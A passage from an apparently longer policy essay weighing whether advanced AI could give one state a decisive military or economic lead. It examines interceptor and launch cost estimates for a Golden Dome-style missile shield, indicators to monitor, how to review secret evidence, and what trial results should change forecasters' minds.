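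A tenfold reduction therefore depends on production costs. Pimpale points out that cost of revenues includes engineers' salaries as well as welding, and that suppliers' prices include their own research. A star tracker, a sensor that determines which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. He attributes most of the difference to research and testing, whose cost the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales. If many components are like this, production costs could fall substantially.

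But total costs could fall tenfold only if the costs that AI cannot reduce, such as metal, propellant and technicians' work, made up no more than about 20% of Rocket Lab's cost of revenues, or 32% of Firefly's. If they made up 40%, total costs would fall about fivefold at Rocket Lab and eightfold at Firefly, even if everything else became free.

Company accounts are too coarse to settle this. An auditor would need the hours worked in each job, the cost of materials, and the same breakdown of the price of each purchased part, going back through the suppliers. Testing needs special attention because AI can plan a test and analyse the results, but someone still has to shake the star tracker, freeze it and heat it in a vacuum chamber, and some tests destroy the hardware. It would be even better to have two teams develop the same component, one with the best AI and one without, and compare what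 each spent before the component passed its tests.

The number of units also matters. Research is a large share of both companies' costs because they make few rockets and spend heavily on designing new ones. If an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop, that adds $100 million to the price of each one in a batch of 100, but only $100,000 in a batch of 100,000. Free research would save the leader little on each interceptor at that scale. Most of the cost reduction would come from mass production, which a rival with large factories could also use. AI might still find a design that is much easier to build, but that saving would appear in production costs, where the evidence is weakest.

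In a longer essay, Pimpale expects the cost of a rocket for a ground-based interceptor to fall to between $1 million and $2 million. He compares this with Rocket Lab's cost of $5.7 million per launch in 2024, which he says includes research on future rockets. That figure probably excludes research, which Rocket Lab lists separately. In 2025, the company flew 21 missions and its launch business had a cost of revenues of $117.8 million, or $5.6 million per launch before any research. Nearly all of the predicted fall would therefore have to come from production and launch operations. Pimpale acknowledges that each interceptor now sits in a silo costing about $21 million, most of it for manual labour and materials that AI would hardly make cheaper. He suggests putting several interceptors in one battery to share the cost.

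### What it costs to stop one more missile

If research and administration were free, Pimpale's $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million, well above the $1 million missile it has to stop. Even the full tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

This comparison assumes one interceptor per missile, but most interceptors in orbit are too far away to reach a missile when it launches. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published figures for a national missile shield like Golden Dome. Its design has 7,800 interceptors in space but could engage only ten targets at once, or one target per 780 interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Each interceptor satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's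 *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

A fair comparison also needs a realistic price for the missile. Submarine-launched missiles cost tens of millions of dollars, so suppose the rival's cost $30 million each. If the leader's first strike destroys 95% of them, the rival has to build another 20, for $600 million, to have one more survive on average. The table shows what the leader would pay for another 780 interceptors to stop that extra survivor.

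| Price of each interceptor satellite | Cost of 780 | Leader's cost for each $1 the rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (the CBO's estimate) | $17.2 billion | $29 |
| $7.3 million (threefold cut) | $5.7 billion | $9.50 |
| $2.2 million (tenfold cut) | $1.7 billion | $2.90 |
| $220,000 (hundredfold cut) | $172 million | $0.29 |

On these assumptions, a tenfold cut in cost would not be enough without a better first strike. If the strike destroyed 99% of the missiles, the rival would have to build 100 of them, at a cost of $3 billion, for one more to survive. With the tenfold cut, the leader would pay only 57 cents for each dollar the rival spent. Better submarine detection could therefore help the leader as much as cheaper interceptors. But the satellites last only five years, so the leader would have to buy four sets over 20 years. Even after a hundredfold cut, it would then spend slightly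 more than the rival if the strike destroyed 95% of the missiles. The calculation leaves out the cost of the silos and submarines the rival would need, which favours the leader, and the cost of the extra warheads the leader would need to destroy them, which favours the rival.

Pimpale's estimate of about $100,000 per interceptor, plus $100,000 to launch it, is close to the bottom row. He starts from a 1988 government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for interceptors in orbit that never went into production. That estimate was $880,000 to $1.47 million per interceptor in today's money. The CBO's price is 15 to 25 times the 1988 estimate, so the choice of starting point matters more than the tenfold saving that AI is supposed to provide.

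The CBO could be wrong too. Hussein (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the office described its analysis as "one illustrative approach" and not as an estimate of any specific proposal. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, objects that such estimates simply multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He may be right, but the actual cost of the space-based interceptors would be better evidence than either estimate. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them and expects to begin adding them to the shield in 2028. Guetlein has also told Congress that they might not be included in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). If they are dropped because of cost,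 that will count against Pimpale's case, at least until AI makes them cheaper.

### Signs to watch for

A government needs to start paying attention before the case is complete. These signs would make each route more or less credible for a state facing a nuclear-armed rival.

| Route | Sign in favour | Sign against |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | The leader's growth keeps accelerating for several years while its rivals' does not | Rivals adopt the same AI within a year or two and the gap stops widening |
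| AI that improves AI | Each advance brings the next one sooner, without more chips | AI does more of the research, but models improve no faster |
| Disarming strike | Interceptor prices collapse in real contracts, and hidden submarines keep losing in trials | Cheap decoys or quieter submarines defeat each new sensor |
| Cyber operations | AI disables a full-scale copy of a defended national network and keeps it down | Defenders find the intruders early or restore service within days |
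| Persuasion and strategy | AI changes important decisions for months, even when the other side has AI advisers | The advantage disappears when the other side uses slightly older AI |
| AI workforces | Robots run and repair a power station for a year without people | Essential repairs still need people, or the AI refuses unlawful orders |
| Undescribed weapons | AI repeatedly takes unforeseen inventions from idea to working prototype in months | Discoveries multiply in mathematics and software, but prototypes take as long as before |

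An impressive achievement, such as opening the first factory run entirely by AI, can happen whether a lead is growing or shrinking. Sytsma therefore advises governments, in his RAND report, to monitor feedbacks as well as capability milestones. Suppose the leader's economy is 10% larger than its rival's, and a year later it is 15% larger. If the gap then grows to 23% and 35% over the next two years, the lead is growing by about half each year and something is probably reinforcing it. If the gap instead grows to 17% and then 18%, the rival is starting to keep up.

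Sytsma suggests measuring how fast AI use is spreading, how much of the resulting income is spent on hardware, and how much the experience of using AI improves the next models. Each measure tracks one link in his model, so they could show which feedback loop was driving the lead and what might weaken it. He also warns that waiting for certainty has risks. A government might therefore reasonably pay for cheap precautions, such as spare transformers, on evidence too weak to justify threatening a war.

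For AI research itself, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures such as how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital rather than labour. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to chips. But it would also shift if chips became more expensive, so no single measure is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace, as further progress gets harder. Persuasive evidence would therefore be a faster pace that more chips and staff cannot explain. METR has reported one at Anthropic, so the next question is whether the pace keeps rising.

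According to the same review, most such evidence comes from researchers at AI companies, who have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes, while the most informative records, such as logs of code changes, stay inside the companies. METR's access to Anthropic's data partly remedied this. Similar access to several companies' data would also show whether one company's lead was growing or all of them were speeding up together.

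Strategy may give less warning than the other routes. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that work as traps, offering a move that looks attractive to an opponent who can't see far enough ahead. An AI might get steadily better at looking ahead with little effect, then suddenly start trapping opponents repeatedly once it could see just beyond their limit. Researchers should therefore measure how many steps ahead each side can reliably plan, as well as who wins.

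Silence from researchers can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Barnett and Scher suggest watching for AI experts who stop publishing or drop out of public life. This is weaker evidence today because AI companies keep so much research secret for commercial reasons. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to see. A lack of visible signs is therefore more reassuring about routes that need satellites and factories than about those that need only software.

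### How to review a secret case

Specialists could still review evidence that is too secret or dangerous to publish. Barnett and Scher already label some research questions as work for governments, including which military methods could establish control over other countries. They also suggest a high-security data centre for testing AI models. A review could be restricted in a similar way, with proponents writing out the full case and reviewers with security clearances trying to refute it using real data on submarines, missiles and command networks. The reviewers should include people who have operated these forces and people who understand the latest AI, and some should work for institutions that gain nothing from a larger weapons budget.

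The public could then learn which parts of the case survived review, how confident the reviewers were and whether any dissented, without learning how the attack would work. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI might work out protected technical facts from unprotected ones, so even a brief statement that a certain kind of sensor had passed could point a rival towards the method. The government should also decide what to publish before it knows the result, because if it announced only reassuring findings, other countries would take its silence as a threat.

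People with access to secret intelligence can still judge it badly. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, examine its intelligence on the Soviet Union. They found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might already have deployed one. A review needs a rule against this kind of reasoning, and the reviewers should state beforehand what evidence they expect to find if the capability exists.

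Proponents can also make secret predictions that they cannot later change. They put a forecast in a file and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When they release the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file is unchanged. The file should also contain some random text, or an opponent could guess likely forecasts and check each one against the code. An independent body should keep a list of all the forecasts so that proponents cannot make many and reveal only the successful one.

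### Results that should change a proponent's mind

Suppose a proponent thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will let the leader follow every enemy submarine by 2036, and both sides agree on a difficult trial in 2031. If the capability is coming, an early version has a 70% chance of passing. If it isn't, there is still a 5% chance of a pass, perhaps because the sea was unusually calm. A pass should raise the proponent's estimate to about 86%, and a failure should lower it to about 12%. The proponent doesn't have to give up after one failure, but should no longer plan as if the capability were likely.

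The cost claim could be tested earlier. If costs fell steadily, a tenfold drop between 2026 and 2035 would require a fall of about 23% a year. By 2030, a rocket component made in the same quantity and to the same standard would cost about 36% of what it does now. If companies that use the best AI have saved only 10% by then, a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s will look very unlikely. Savings could come late, once AI is good enough to redesign whole factories, but a proponent who expects that should predict when it will happen.

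The case for a disarming strike would be weakened most if a team of specialists, working with AI several months behind the leader's, repeatedly found cheap ways to keep enough warheads safe. The case for an intelligence explosion would be weakened most if AI did nearly all the research for several years and progress stayed at a constant pace.

A proponent can always reply that the next AI will succeed where this one failed. That may be true, but no trial can count against the claim unless the proponent specifies what capability they expect and by when. Likewise, skeptics who would dismiss even 300 successful submarine hunts because a real war is different should explain what evidence short of a war would persuade them.
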